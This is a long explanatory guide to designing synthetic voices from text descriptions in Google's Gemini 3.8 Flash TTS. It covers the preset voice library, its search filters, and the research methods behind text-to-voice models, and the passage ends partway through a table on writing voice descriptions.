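# Designing synthetic voices from text prompts in Gemini 3.8 Flash TTS

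## What Gemini 3.8 Flash TTS is and what makes up a voice

Gemini 3.8 Flash TTS is a text-to-speech (TTS) model, which turns written text into spoken audio. Google released it in September 2026. Satellite navigation and telephone menus use TTS, and publishers use it for audiobooks, podcasts and dubbed video. Google's earlier speech models read scripts in ready-made voices. With this one, a user can describe a speaker in ordinary language, such as a retired ferry captain with a gravelly voice and a Cornish accent, and get a new synthetic voice. Google calls this voice design. The user can save the voice and have it read any script.

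A text-to-speech (TTS) model turns text into audio and should speak exactly the words it is given. Google's developer guide, *Text-to-speech generation (TTS)*, recommends TTS for work that needs exact recitation, and a separate product, the Live API, for open-ended spoken conversation. (An API, or application programming interface, lets one program send requests to another.) A talking assistant can still use TTS if a language model writes each reply and the TTS model then speaks it. The output is usually a WAV file with 24,000 samples of the sound wave per second.

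A script leaves open much about who is speaking and how they say the words. "The last train leaves at nine" could be spoken by a child or a pensioner, and the speaker could be reading out a timetable or rushing to catch the train. Any spoken version has to settle both who is speaking and how they speak, which are different kinds of choices.

### Speaker identity and delivery

Speaker identity is the set of lasting traits that let a listener recognise a speaker: timbre, apparent age, accent and usual pitch. Timbre is the quality that makes two voices sound different at the same pitch and loudness, much as a clarinet and a violin sound different on the same note. Delivery is how someone speaks a given line: the emotion, pace, volume and word emphasis.

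Suppose two people say the sentence about the train. Moira is in her sixties and from Glasgow, and Ben is in his early twenties and from Toronto. Each says it once calmly and once in alarm.

| | Calm | Alarmed |
|---|---|---|
| Moira | A low, rough, older Glaswegian voice; slow and even, with no word standing out | The same low, rough, older Glaswegian voice; fast and loud, with the weight on "last" |
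| Ben | A light, fairly high, young Canadian voice; slow and even, with no word standing out | The same light, young Canadian voice; fast and loud, with the weight on "last" |

Each row has the same speaker with two different deliveries, and each column has the same delivery from two different speakers. A friend of Moira's in the next room would recognize her in both moods, and a stranger who spoke no English could probably tell which of the four recordings sounded alarmed.

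Pitch is partly a lasting trait and partly a matter of prosody, meaning the rhythm, stress, pitch movement and pace of speech. Moira's usual pitch is a lasting trait, but the rise in her voice when she is alarmed is prosody. Accent can also be lasting or temporary. An actor can put on an accent for one line, while the character's own accent should last the whole book. Google's advice to developers roughly follows this division. Google gives "high pitch, cheerful and excited inflection" as a reasonable direction for a single turn, but warns against using such directions to change a speaker's age, gender or permanent accent. Both new models can, however, follow temporary changes of dialect line by line, according to *Gemini can now clone your voice and perform scripts like an actor* (Keverenge, 2026).

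The distinction matters in practice because a request to Gemini 3.8 sets the voice and the delivery separately. In Google's simplest example, the text is "Have a wonderful day!", the voice is a ready-made one called Kore, and the direction is "cheerful and friendly". The direction goes in a style field, which is separate from the text and describes how to deliver the whole turn. If the user replaces Kore with Puck, another ready-made voice, a different person seems to be speaking. If the user keeps Kore and changes the direction to "whispered urgently", the same person should seem to be whispering, although with speech models the speaker's identity sometimes changes along with the mood. An unwanted change of speaker identity, within a recording or between recordings, is called voice drift.

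### The September 2026 release

Google announced Gemini 3.8 Flash TTS and Gemini 3.8 Flash-Lite TTS on 23 September 2026, in *Gemini 3.8 text-to-speech says hello* (Rechis and Cowen, 2026). Google pitched the models as taking voice generation "from static presets into a dynamic creative studio", a line quoted in *Gemini 3.8 TTS can design voices from prompts and clone them* (Constantin, 2026). Google's release notes for developers date general availability a day earlier, to 22 September. General availability means that a product is finished, unlike a preview, which the company may still change.

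Flash TTS is the model for creative work. Constantin mentions games, audiobooks and podcasts, and Google adds difficult pronunciations, regional and minority dialects, scripts full of laughs and sighs, and long narrations that need a consistent voice. Flash-Lite TTS is the cheaper model, for large volumes and quick replies. Google recommends it for read-aloud features, everyday speech by a single speaker, and voice agents, the programs that talk to customers on the telephone or in an app. Google DeepMind's product page, *Speech generation*, also lists Flash-Lite for video dubbing and podcasts, so the two models' uses seem to overlap.

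Flash TTS and Flash-Lite take requests in the same format, so developers can switch between them by changing a single setting. One reason to check before switching is that Flash-Lite supports fewer languages. Google says Flash TTS handles more than 130 and Flash-Lite more than 100. Swedish, Finnish, Thai and Swahili are among those that only Flash TTS covers.

Both models are available through the Gemini API and Google AI Studio, a website where users can try Google's models without building a program. For people who don't develop software, Keverenge reports that Flash TTS is rolling out to Gemini Notebook, Google's research assistant, and Flash-Lite to Google Vids, its video maker for workplaces. Support in the Gemini Enterprise API, for large companies, was to come later, according to 杨's report for a Chinese financial news site, *谷歌将文本转语音并入Gemini模型家族*.

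### From thirty fixed voices to new ones

Google was already selling expressive speech before Gemini 3.8 Flash TTS. In December 2025 it improved two preview models, Gemini 2.5 Flash TTS for speed and Gemini 2.5 Pro TTS for quality. Google's *Improving Gemini Text-to-Speech models for better control and capabilities* describes how Wondercraft, an audio platform, used the models for lifelike conversations between several speakers, and how Toonsutra used them to voice the characters in its stories. Gemini 3.1 Flash TTS followed as a preview on 15 April 2026. *Gemini 3.1 Flash TTS* (Meshram and Gubin, 2026) presents the model's main novelty as "granular audio tags", short marks in the script that direct the speech.

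None of these models could create a new voice. Developers had to pick a name from a fixed list, as Google instructed in its documentation for 3.1. Loupia (2026), in *Gemini 3.8*, counts 30 voices before the September release. Any other direction had to go in the prompt, the written instruction that accompanied the script. For the 2.5 models, Google Cloud, the company's business computing arm, allowed up to 4,000 bytes each for the prompt and the script.

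Two test pages by the programmer Simon Willison show how prompting changed between Gemini 3.1 and 3.8. The April page, for 3.1, appears in a screenshot on his weblog (Willison, 2026). It had a menu of fixed voices for each of two speakers and a single box, labelled "Script / Prompt", for everything else: the instruction to turn a conversation into speech, the speakers' names, their lines, and a yawn in square brackets. The model had to work out which words to speak and which to treat as instructions. The September page, *Gemini 3.8 TTS Playground* (Willison, 2026), used the same two voices, Puck and Kore, for a pair of gossiping seagulls. It gave each line its own box for delivery, separate from the words to be spoken. The delivery was "excited and gossipy" for one gull and "calm and unimpressed" for the other.

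The change to speaker identity is larger than the change to delivery. With the older models, a user who wanted a character that none of the thirty voices matched chose the nearest one and described the rest, often in several paragraphs under headings such as "Audio Profile" and "Director's Notes". The user had to include this description in every request. Google now says these long descriptions are the most common cause of voice drift. It recommends putting the same creative effort into designing the voice once, then reusing that voice across requests with little or no further direction.

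Google now offers four sources for a voice:

- The studio presets are 30 curated voices, each with a name and a brief label, such as Kore ("Firm") or Algenib ("Gravelly").
- The Extended Voice Library holds many more ready-made voices, which bring the total to over 2,000 by Constantin's account.
- Voice design makes a new synthetic voice from a written description, with no recording from the user.
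- Voice cloning, which Google calls voice replication, reproduces a particular person's voice from a recording, once that person has given consent.

A request for a single speaker works in much the same way wherever the voice came from. Every saved voice, whether designed or cloned, has a voice ID that begins with "voice_". The user puts this ID where a name such as "Kore" would otherwise go. Constantin's examples of what people might ask for include a high-energy DJ from Melbourne and a Japanese dragon, and these voices would be used in the same way.

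A single request can generate a conversation between two speakers, but Google limits this to ready-made voices. For a dialogue between voices designed from prompts, a user has to generate each turn separately and join the recordings.

### Which of the two models can design a voice

Google's product page and developer documentation differ on whether Flash-Lite TTS can design voices from prompts. The Google DeepMind product page describes creating a cast of voices from simple prompts, with a footnote that reads "Gemini 3.8 Flash TTS only." The footnote was still there on 20 November 2026. In the developer documentation, as of 27 October, the table of supported models has a voice design column with a tick for both Flash TTS and Flash-Lite TTS, and a dash for Gemini 3.1 Flash TTS and 2.5 Pro TTS.

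The remaining evidence slightly supports the footnote. Google DeepMind publishes general speech quality results for both models, but a voice design score only for Flash TTS. This could mean that Flash-Lite lacks the feature, or that Google entered only its stronger model. Google's release notes don't settle the question, because they list voice design as part of the joint release without assigning it to either model. Constantin credits voice design to Flash TTS, but also credits it with cloning, for which Google's documentation specifically recommends Flash-Lite. Press reports that Flash TTS has a feature are therefore poor evidence that Flash-Lite lacks it.

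Both answers could be right if they concern different steps. To create a voice, the user sends a description to the part of the API that manages voices and gets back a voice ID and a short sample recording. To generate speech, the user later sends a separate request with a script, that voice ID and the name of a TTS model. Google DeepMind may be restricting the first step, while the tick in the documentation may mean that Flash-Lite can speak in a designed voice that already exists. This is a guess, since neither the footnote nor the table comes with an explanation, and one of them could simply be wrong.

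The doubt matters little to most users. Google says in both answers that Flash TTS supports voice design, so that is the model to choose when creating a voice. The doubt matters more to someone who wants to use a designed voice at Flash-Lite's lower price, for example to read out thousands of product descriptions. They can test this with one short line by sending the saved voice ID to Flash-Lite, checking whether the request goes through, and listening to whether the speaker is the same.

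## Finding a preset voice before designing a new one

Google's library may already have the kind of voice a user wants. Anyone can browse, filter and listen to the voices in Google AI Studio, and developers can search the library through the API.

### What the library holds

The 30 studio presets have short labels that describe different qualities. "Gravelly" describes timbre and "Youthful" describes apparent age, while "Excitable" is closer to a description of delivery. Some voices share a label, so a user who wants a firm voice still has to listen to Kore, Orus and Alnilam to choose between them. None of the labels mentions an accent, and the voices' names, mostly those of stars and moons, don't indicate how they sound.

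The Extended Voice Library is more useful to someone looking for a particular accent or character. Google sorts it by language, regional accent, character type and intended use. Constantin mentions Mexican Spanish, Quebec French and Scots English among the regional varieties.

Google has published inconsistent figures for the size of the library. On release day, Constantin and Willison both reported more than 2,000 voices. Google's developer guide has "hundreds" beyond the 30 presets. Google DeepMind gives both "over a thousand" and "thousands" on the same product page. Google's release notes have the lowest figure, "150+ prebuilt and custom voices".

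The best evidence is a count from Willison's test page, which downloads the catalogue from Google's API and showed 2,089 voices on release day. The API also returns voices that the user has designed or cloned, so a few of those could have been Willison's own. But Google allows only 200 saved voices per project, so at least 1,889 were Google's. The figure of 2,000 was therefore right or very nearly right, and "150+" was far too low. Google may have written the lower figures when the library was smaller, though this is a guess. The count is of catalogue entries, so if Google lists the same speaker under several languages, there are fewer distinct voices.

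Developers can easily miss part of the catalogue because the API returns 50 voices per request by default and at most 1,000. Downloading all 2,089 therefore takes at least three requests. The choice of voices also depends on where someone uses the models. Scenario, another company that hosts them, offers only 30 preset voices and 24 language settings, according to its help page *Gemini TTS* (2026).

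### Searching the library

Google provides these filters for searching through the API:

| Filter | What it selects | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Language | A standard code for a language, often with a country | en-US, en-GB |
| Region | A code for a country or a larger area | US, GB |
| Accent | The name of a regional accent | American, British |
| Gender | The gender that listeners are likely to hear | female, male, neutral |
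| Pitch | One of three classes | low, medium, high |
| Persona | A type of character | "Warm, Friendly", Narrator |
| Context | The use that suits the voice best | Audiobook, Conversational, News |
| Type | Where the voice came from | prebuilt, prompted (designed), replicated (cloned) |
| Free text | Any run of letters in the voice's name or description | warm |

A search returns voices that match every filter and at least one value selected in each. For example, a search for low or medium pitch and the Audiobook context returns only voices labeled Audiobook that also have a low or medium pitch label.

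Suppose a publisher wants a warm, lower-pitched British narrator for an audiobook. The search could be:

*language is en-GB* AND *(pitch is low OR pitch is medium)* AND *context is Audiobook* AND *type is prebuilt* AND *the name or description contains "warm"*

Setting the type to "prebuilt" keeps the publisher's own saved voices out of the results. Google's sample search is similar, but it filters for female voices and includes American as well as British English, and conversational as well as audiobook voices.

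Here is how the publisher's search would treat four invented voices, all of them prebuilt:

| Voice | Language | Pitch | Context | Description | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rowan | en-GB | low | Audiobook | "A warm, unhurried storyteller" | Found |
| Isla | en-GB | medium | Audiobook | "Warm and clear" | Found, because medium pitch is allowed |
| Grant | en-US | low | Audiobook | "Warm and fatherly" | Missed, because the language is wrong |
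| Edith | en-GB | low | Audiobook | "A kindly, gentle reader" | Missed, because "warm" is not in the description |

Edith might be the best narrator of the four. The free-text search matches only letters, so a publisher who types "warm" will miss a voice described as "kindly" instead. If a search finds too little, it makes sense to drop the free text first. In general, adding another value to a filter can only lengthen the list of results, and adding another filter can only shorten it.

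Free-text search is hard to avoid because Google offers no filter for age or timbre. It finds an elderly speaker or a rough voice only if the description mentions that quality. Short words work badly because the search also matches them inside longer words. A search for "old" also finds "bold" and "golden", so "elderly" is a better choice. The search also treats the query as one phrase, so "warm gravelly" finds only descriptions with those two words side by side.

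Searching by accent can also take some trial and error, because Google gives only "American" and "British" as examples. A Glaswegian voice might be labeled "Scottish" rather than "British", so it's safer to search for all en-GB voices first and read the accent labels in the results.

### The filters don't change a voice

These filters, which Google calls parameters, are catalogue labels for choosing between existing voices, and they don't change how a voice sounds. Setting the pitch filter to "low" only removes the medium and high voices from the list. The later request for speech contains the name of the chosen voice but no pitch value.

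Pitch has only three classes, so a user can't ask for a voice at 110 hertz or one slightly lower than Kore. Google doesn't say where the classes divide, or whether "low" for a woman's voice means low for a woman or low for any speaker. The two readings would give quite different results, because women's voices are on average considerably higher than men's. Users can only find out by listening to a few voices.

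The other labels are just as loose. A voice labeled "Audiobook" can also read a news bulletin, since the label is only Google's opinion of what suits the voice best. Labels don't change how a voice sounds, but the style field can, for example by raising the pitch for a single turn. Google has also promised voice remixing, which will alter an existing voice's timbre, pitch, pace or accent based on a written instruction. Constantin reported in September that it was "coming soon".

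### Languages and accents

Google lists 130 languages for Flash TTS and 101 for Flash-Lite. For the previous model, Gemini 3.1 Flash TTS, Google Cloud listed over 70. The new totals are slightly high because Google counts some languages once for each script, which makes no difference to a listener. Banjar, Chinese, Kashmiri, Minangkabau and Standard Arabic each appear twice.

When Google lists a language, it promises that the model can read text in that language aloud, but not in any particular regional accent. English, French, Spanish and Portuguese each have a single entry, so users can't learn from the list whether the model can sound like someone from Liverpool or Montreal. A few entries do specify a regional variety, such as Egyptian Arabic and the Persian of Afghanistan.

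Accent depends heavily on the choice of voice. The models detect the language from the script, but a sentence like "The last train leaves at nine" doesn't indicate whether the speaker is from Glasgow or Toronto. Google therefore advises users who want a lasting regional accent to pick a regional voice from the library or design one. A regional voice changes only the pronunciation, so if a Quebec character should use Quebec expressions, the writer has to put them in the script.

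Listing a language doesn't guarantee quality either. Google DeepMind publishes the results of blind tests, in which listeners choose between recordings without knowing which model made them, for only seven languages or varieties: English, Japanese, Brazilian Portuguese, Vietnamese, Modern Standard Arabic, Hindi and Mexican Spanish. Flash-Lite scored higher than Flash TTS in English, Brazilian Portuguese and Vietnamese, so the more expensive model may not always sound better. For a language such as Kamba or Latgalian, it would help to have a native speaker listen to a sample before making a long recording.

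The Gemini app has its own regional voices, which are easy to confuse with those in the TTS library. Keverenge (2026) reports in *Google expands Gemini’s voice options with 66 new regional accents* that Google began adding 66 of them in November 2026. They cover seven varieties of language, including Indian English and Korean, and the British voices include Geordie, Scouse and Brummie. They are for talking with the assistant and for reading its replies aloud, so a developer shouldn't expect to find the same voices in the TTS library. They are also harder to search, because the app doesn't label them by region, while the TTS library has an accent filter. Keverenge adds that Gemini has had trouble keeping to one accent during conversations, and that Google hasn't confirmed whether the update fixes this. Although that problem concerns the assistant, it's a good reason to test a regional TTS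 voice on more than one sentence.

### When a preset is the better choice

Using a preset voice is quicker than designing one. The user can listen to a preset before building anything around it, then put its name in a request, whereas a designed voice needs a written description and perhaps several attempts. Many pleasant, clear voices would suit a navigation app or a company's telephone menu, so there is little reason to design one for these uses.

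Presets also need less maintenance. Google deletes a designed or cloned voice after a year without use, so a publisher that designs a narrator for a novel and doesn't use it again until the sequel eighteen months later would find the voice gone. Presets aren't deleted for lack of use, and they don't count toward a project's limit of 200 saved voices.

The strongest reason to choose presets is that a single request can generate a two-speaker conversation only if both voices are ready-made, so a designed voice can't be paired even with a preset such as Kore. Voices from the extended library probably qualify as well as the 30 studio presets, because Google's search filter classes both as "prebuilt" and Willison's test page lets users search the whole catalogue for each speaker.

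Generating the whole scene at once saves work. Willison generated a 78-second conversation between two pelicans in about 20 seconds for 2.74 cents. The speakers can also overlap, so that one murmurs "oh really?" while the other is still talking. With designed voices, the user has to mix in overlapping speech by hand and join the separate turns. Before joining them, Google tells developers to remove the 44-byte header from each WAV file or to request raw audio instead.

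Presets lose most of this advantage in a scene with three or more characters, because a single request can't include more than two speakers anyway.

### When to design a voice instead

A user with several requirements may find few matches among the 2,089 preset voices. If Google had divided them evenly among 130 languages, each language would have about 16. Sorting those 16 by three classes of pitch and by male or female would leave two or three voices in each group, before the user had asked for an age, an accent or a personality. Google has surely not divided them evenly, and English probably has far more than 16, but each added requirement still leaves fewer voices to choose from in any language. A user can probably find a calm British woman easily, but would probably have to write a description to get a retired ferry captain with a gravelly voice and a Cornish accent.

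A user might also want a voice that other customers don't have. Every preset is available to all API users, so a bank that chooses Kore for its telephone line may hear Kore in a rival's advertisements. The risk is greatest with the best-known presets, such as Puck and Kore, which were already available with Gemini 3.1 and which many listeners may have heard before. This hardly matters for a bedtime story app, but it could matter a good deal for a game's hero or for a company that wants customers to recognise its voice. A designed voice doesn't appear in the public library, although another customer who writes a similar description may get a similar voice.

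## How a model turns a written description into a voice

A user can describe a voice in a sentence, such as a retired ferry captain with a gravelly voice and a Cornish accent, without supplying a recording. Google explains in its developer guide how to make such a request, but not how the model turns the sentence into a voice. Researchers have described similar systems in more detail, several of them in 2026. To build these systems, developers collect recordings with written descriptions, train a model on the pairs, and then use the model to generate a voice from a description that was not in its training data.

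### What Google has disclosed

Each designed voice comes with a sample recording, which the user can fetch again later. Google says it trained the Gemini 3.8 TTS models to "anchor on the audio reference first". An audio reference is a recording that a speech model imitates when it generates new speech. Google advises developers to let the speech vary naturally around the "stable point" that this reference provides.

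The advice covers designed voices, so a designed voice probably relies on reference audio. That audio is most likely the sample recording, though Google may instead store numbers computed from it. Either way, the description would matter only when the user creates the voice. This is an inference, because Google's guide doesn't explain what a voice ID refers to.

The usual source for a model's architecture and training data is its model card, a short document about how a company built and tested the model. Google DeepMind's *Model cards* lists one card, updated on 24 September 2026, for the two Gemini 3.8 TTS models and two related Live models. The company's cards for other audio models are brief on both subjects. *Gemini 3.5 Audio (Live Translate, Transcribe, Transcribe Live)* (Google DeepMind, 2026) lists Gemini 3 Pro, a general-purpose model, as the basis of three translation and transcription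 models, and refers readers to the Gemini 3 Pro card for details. In March, Google DeepMind (2026) also named Gemini 3 Pro as the basis of Gemini 3.1 Flash Live, a model for spoken conversation.

The 3.8 TTS models may have a similar origin. Since at least June 2025, Google has described Gemini as a model that natively understands and generates both text and sound (Bapna and Sainath, 2025, *Advanced audio dialog and generation with Gemini 2.5*). Building a TTS model on a general model would help it interpret descriptions, because it would already have learned from text what a ferry captain is. But the cards for the sibling models don't cover Gemini 3.8, so this origin is also an inference.

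Google DeepMind's product page lists a limit of about 8,000 tokens of input and 64,000 of output. Tokens are the small units, such as word fragments, that a language model processes one after another. The TTS models produce only audio, so the output limit suggests that they generate sound as a sequence of tokens, as many published systems do. This is weak evidence, because Google could be using tokens only to measure and bill for audio.

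### Where the training descriptions come from

A voice design model needs a very large number of recordings with descriptions of the speakers. Plenty of recorded speech exists, but hardly any of it comes with a description such as "a hoarse man in his fifties who speaks slowly". Paying people to write descriptions for tens of thousands of hours of speech would be slow and expensive.

Leng and colleagues automated the work of describing recordings in *PromptTTS 2* (2023), using one model to recognise traits such as gender and speed in each recording and a language model to turn the results into sentences. Lyth and King (2024) labelled 45,000 hours of speech by machine for gender, accent, pitch, speaking rate and recording conditions. The company Hugging Face later built its open Parler-TTS models on their method.

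For *Vox-Profile*, Feng, Lee and colleagues (2025) used more than 15 public datasets of English speech to train classifiers, which are programs that sort recordings into categories. In one example, the classifiers label the speaker as a senior woman, probably with an Australian or similar accent, who sounds angry and speaks fluently. A program then writes these labels out as a sentence, keeping the word "likely" for the accent. The description from human labels mentions her Australian accent but not her age or anger, so a machine-written caption can include more detail.

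It can also be wrong. These are the results for the classifier that did best overall:

| Trait | Number of categories | Correct labels |
|---|---|---|
| Sex | 2 | 98.0% |
| Age group | 3 | 69.5% |
| Broad accent region | 3 | 92.8% |
| Narrow accent | 16 | 75.8% |

If the errors were independent, the classifier would label sex, age group and narrow accent all correctly for only about 52% of recordings (0.98 × 0.695 × 0.758). A model can still learn from imperfect captions, because random errors partly cancel out over thousands of recordings. Systematic errors do more harm. If a classifier regularly labels Welsh speakers as English, a model trained on its captions will learn to associate the label "English" with some Welsh accents.

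The categories are also coarse. Under this scheme, the most detailed caption possible for a real Cornish ferry captain would describe a man over 60 with an English accent and a raspy or guttural voice. England is a single accent category, so the caption couldn't mention Cornwall, and no category covers his job. A model that learned from these captions alone would have no examples of "Cornish" or "ferry captain".

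Newer systems use richer descriptions. *CapTalk* (2026) attributes the late arrival of voice design, compared with image generation, largely to a lack of models that could describe speech well. Better models have since made it practical to caption large sets of recordings in detail. *TTSonic* (2026), a speech generation system, is trained on three kinds of description: a list of attributes, an account of the overall style, and a role to play. One kind is picked at random for each recording. The same voice might therefore be described as "male, elderly, low pitch, rough", as "a slow, weathered voice with some warmth in it", or as "an old sailor telling a story in a pub". A model trained on all three should cope with users who write in any of these ways.

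### Reading the description

The next component is a text encoder, which converts the description into numbers. *TTSonic* uses a ready-made encoder, Qwen3-Embedding, and leaves it unchanged during training. This encoder turns the whole description into a single list of numbers, called an embedding. Descriptions with similar meanings get similar embeddings, so "gravelly" and "rasping" should lead to similar voices. Google's voice library search, by contrast, matches only letters.

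In *TTSonic*, a language model infers a profile of the voice before the request is encoded. For the ferry captain, the profile might specify a man, an age over 60, a low pitch, a rough texture and a Cornish accent. The system joins the profile to the user's words and encodes them together. The profile states traits that "retired" and "ferry captain" only imply, and the user's words keep details that the profile does not cover.

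*VoiceSculptor* (2026) describes a similar breakdown into attributes. Because the model generalised poorly to unfamiliar wording, its developers added a retrieval step that looks up descriptions similar to the user's request and close to the training material, then uses them as extra guidance. When they removed components one at a time, they found that both the attributes and the retrieval helped. In January 2026 they reported the best results of any open-source system on InstructTTSEval-Zh, a Chinese test of how well speech models follow instructions. They also found that larger models and richer training data improved results predictably.

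### From numbers to sound

Many systems represent the voice as a speaker embedding, a list of numbers computed from a recording. Two recordings of the same person should give similar lists even if the words differ. Programs that verify callers by voice compare these lists. Speech models can also imitate someone by computing the embedding from reference audio and generating new speech to match it.

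*TTSonic* replaces only the first part of that process. With reference audio, the system computes the speaker embedding from the recording. With a description, a separate voice design module generates an embedding of the same kind, and the rest of the system works as before:

1. A language model converts the script into semantic tokens, which are codes for the content of the speech.
2. The voice design module generates a speaker embedding from the description.
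3. An acoustic decoder combines the tokens with the embedding and produces the sound.

*VoTSpeech* (2026) also generates the voice before the speech, but its model predicts a richer representation, which combines a speaker embedding with a summary of other features of the audio. This representation is meant to match the description and also hold enough fine acoustic detail to sound like a person. The system feeds it both to the language model that plans the speech and to the component that generates the sound, whereas *TTSonic* feeds the speaker embedding to the acoustic stage.

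The difference probably matters for accents. A Glaswegian accent involves different vowels and intonation as well as a different timbre. If a language model settles some of the pronunciation before the voice is introduced, the later stage may change the timbre more easily than the accent. Feeding the voice into both stages should help, but this is an inference from the designs that a direct comparison would need to confirm.

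Other systems have no separate step for the voice. Lyth and King trained a model to generate audio tokens directly from a description and a script. A program called a neural codec first compresses recordings into sequences of these tokens, each standing for a tiny piece of sound. The model learns to predict the next token from the description, the script and the tokens so far, much as a chatbot predicts the next piece of a word. The codec's decoder then turns the finished sequence back into a sound wave. *CapTalk*, a newer system of this type, extends the method from single utterances to dialogue.

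*VoiceDesigner* (2026) uses diffusion, a method that starts from random noise and removes it in stages until speech remains. A single model can generate a voice from a description, copy a voice from a recording, or edit a recording according to an instruction. An edit can make the speaker sound happy without changing the speaker's identity, or it can make the voice darker. This is close to the voice remixing Google has promised, although Google hasn't explained how its version will work.

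### Why one description produces many voices

Many different voices fit the description "a tired middle-aged man." The phrase doesn't specify his accent, his usual pitch or whether his voice is smooth or hoarse, all of which are fixed in any recording. Researchers call this the one-to-many problem.

A longer description narrows the range of possible voices but never specifies just one. Vox-Profile's categories for sex, age and accent allow 2 × 3 × 16 = 96 combinations. More than a billion people speak English, so each combination covers over ten million of them on average. Adding "hoarse" and "slow" would still match many people. People can recognise a friend from a word or two on the telephone, but they would struggle to write a description that fits only that friend.

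The problem also affects how developers train a model. Suppose a voice consisted of a single number, its usual pitch, and the training data included two men captioned "a tired middle-aged man", one at 90 hertz and the other at 150. A model trained to make the single prediction with the smallest average squared error would predict 120 hertz, which matches neither man. With real voices, this averaging tends to produce a bland result. To produce a convincing individual, the system has to pick one of the possible voices at random, which is called sampling.

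A written description leaves out some details of a voice. Leng and colleagues designed PromptTTS 2 to address this by adding a variation network, which samples the missing details. They trained the network on details taken from real recordings so that the values it samples would be plausible.

*TTSonic* uses a newer sampling method, flow matching. In its simplest form, each training step starts with a real speaker embedding, *x*₁, and a list of random numbers of the same length, *x*₀. The system picks a random time *t* between 0 and 1 and mixes the two lists:

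*x*ₜ = (1 − *t*) *x*₀ + *t* *x*₁

When *t* is 0 the mixture is pure noise, and when *t* is 1 it is the real voice. The network receives the mixture, the time and the encoded description, *c*, and predicts the direction from the noise to the voice. Training reduces the squared error of that prediction, *v*:

error = ‖*v*(*x*ₜ, *t*, *c*) − (*x*₁ − *x*₀)‖²

To design a voice, the system draws new random numbers and moves them in the predicted direction, in small steps, until *t* reaches 1, which gives a new speaker embedding. In the example with two men, a perfectly trained model would turn any starting number below zero into a voice at 90 hertz and any number above zero into a voice at 150 hertz. Each voice would result from half of all requests, and no request would produce the average of the two.

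Systems that generate audio tokens also use sampling. The model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the system picks one at random according to those probabilities. Later tokens have to fit the earlier ones, so a recording that begins in a deep, hoarse voice will usually continue in it. A second attempt with the same description may begin and continue in a lighter voice.

Some companies build this variation into their products. In ElevenLabs' *Generate Voice Previews From Description*, a guide for developers, one description produces three previews, each with its own ID, and the user saves a favourite as a permanent voice. Fish Audio's *Voice Design* also returns several candidates. Qwen Cloud, which sells Alibaba's Qwen speech models, returns one preview and tells users who don't like it to create another voice. Google's API also returns one sample with each new voice,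 so a user who wants to compare three versions of a ferry captain's voice has to send the description three times.

ElevenLabs also lets users control how closely the voice follows the description, through a setting called guidance scale in ElevenLabs' *What kind of voices can I create using Voice Design?*. The company doesn't explain the method there, but the name matches a common technique for diffusion and flow models. The model makes one prediction with the description and one without it, and the system exaggerates the difference:

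*v* = *v*(without) + *w* × [*v*(with) − *v*(without)]

When *w* is 1, the result is the ordinary prediction. Raising *w* makes the voice match the description more closely but usually reduces variety, and very high values can make the output sound unnatural.

### Why saving the voice solves the problem

A publisher needs the ferry captain to sound like the same man in chapter nine as in chapter one. If the system sampled a new voice from the description for every chapter, he would sound like a different retired seaman each time. The solution is to sample the voice once, save it and generate all later speech from it. *CapTalk* likewise argues that designed voices are of little use unless people can reuse them reliably in new lines and conversations.

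Systems can save a voice in different forms. *TTSonic*'s speaker embedding is an obvious thing to save, since it is a list of numbers already separate from the script. The VoiceSculptor system instead saves a recording of a line it generates in the new voice, which a cloning model uses as reference audio for everything else. *VoiceSculptor* reports that designed voices carried over reliably to other speech models this way.

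Google may use its sample recordings as reference audio, as VoiceSculptor does, or it may store an embedding and make the sample only so that the user can hear the voice.

Because the work has two stages, a different model can handle each one. At Qwen Cloud, one model designs the voice and another generates speech with it. The user has to choose the speech model in advance, and requests to use the voice with any other model fail. Gemini may have a similar restriction, so a voice designed with Flash TTS might not work in Flash-Lite.

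Saving a voice fixes the speaker, but the model can still place stress or pauses differently each time it reads a line. It also has to infer anything the reference recording doesn't contain. For instance, if the ferry captain speaks calmly throughout the recording, it holds little information about how he would shout.

The reference also helps explain why long written directions can cause voice drift. If the style field calls for "an ancient, wheezing sailor" and the reference sounds like a healthy man of 65, the model gets conflicting information about the speaker's age. Google warns that even an instruction such as "maintain identical timbre" makes drift more likely, because it adds text but no information about the voice.

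A saved description is therefore a poor backup for a saved voice. If Google deletes the ferry captain's voice after a year without use, sending the same description again will probably produce a different voice that also sounds plausible for a ferry captain.

### Why rare voices and accents come out worse

A model learns best from what appears often in its training data. Suppose a dataset has 20,000 speakers, of whom half are women, 2% are Scottish, 10% are over 60 and 5% have rough voices. If these traits are independent, the expected number of speakers like Moira, the Glaswegian woman in her sixties with a low, rough voice, is 20,000 × 0.5 × 0.02 × 0.1 × 0.05 = 1.

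The model would have to build most of her voice from other speakers, taking the accent from younger Scots and the roughness from older people elsewhere. This can work, and voice design is useful largely because it can. But if most of the older women in the data were American, asking for an older woman could also make the accent sound more American.

Labelling makes the problem worse for accents with few recordings. Feng and colleagues couldn't reliably classify some accents because existing datasets had too few examples, so they grouped them under "Other". This category includes Finnish speakers of English and speakers from every part of Africa except South Africa. Captions based on these labels would use the same label for a Finnish accent and a Kenyan one, so a model trained on thousands of recordings of both still couldn't learn which name belongs to which accent.

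Accents also seem to be a weak point in commercial products. In results that Google DeepMind published, Flash TTS and two rival systems all scored lower on accents than on voice qualities.

The kind of recording matters as well as the number. The SII-OpenMOSS Team argue in *MOSS-VoiceGenerator* (2026) that most voice design models learn from careful studio recordings, and so produce clean, well-articulated speech without the "lived-in qualities" of real voices. They trained their own open-source model on expressive speech from films. Listeners preferred it to other voice design models overall, as well as for naturalness and how well it followed instructions. This fits the team's explanation, but the models also differ in other ways, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the film speech. A stricter test would be to train the same model once on studio speech and once on film speech.

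Trying again helps only with some of these failures. If one in five attempts at the ferry captain has a convincing Cornish accent, ten attempts give an 89% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.8¹⁰). If the model has never learned a Cornish accent, it may produce a general West Country accent or a stereotyped pirate voice every time. Several attempts with the same description can distinguish the two cases. If some have the right accent, it's worth generating more, but if all have the same wrong one, it's better to change the description or look for a regional preset.

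## Writing the description and creating the voice

Google DeepMind suggests describing a voice by naming a persona, such as a documentary narrator or a fantasy character, or by specifying traits such as accent, age, pitch and texture. Most users will want to do both, because a persona conveys a general impression in a few words and the traits rule out voices that fit the persona but not the intended use.

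### What a description can set

The description is the place for anything that should stay the same in every line. The style field isn't suited to correcting a speaker's age, gender or accent later, so a mistake in one of these usually means creating another voice. Here are the main traits, each with a vague and a more precise wording:

| Trait | Vague | Precise | What the precise wording fixes |
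|---|---|---|---|
| Role | "a narrator" | "a museum guide talking to a small group" | A conversational manner and a moderate volume |
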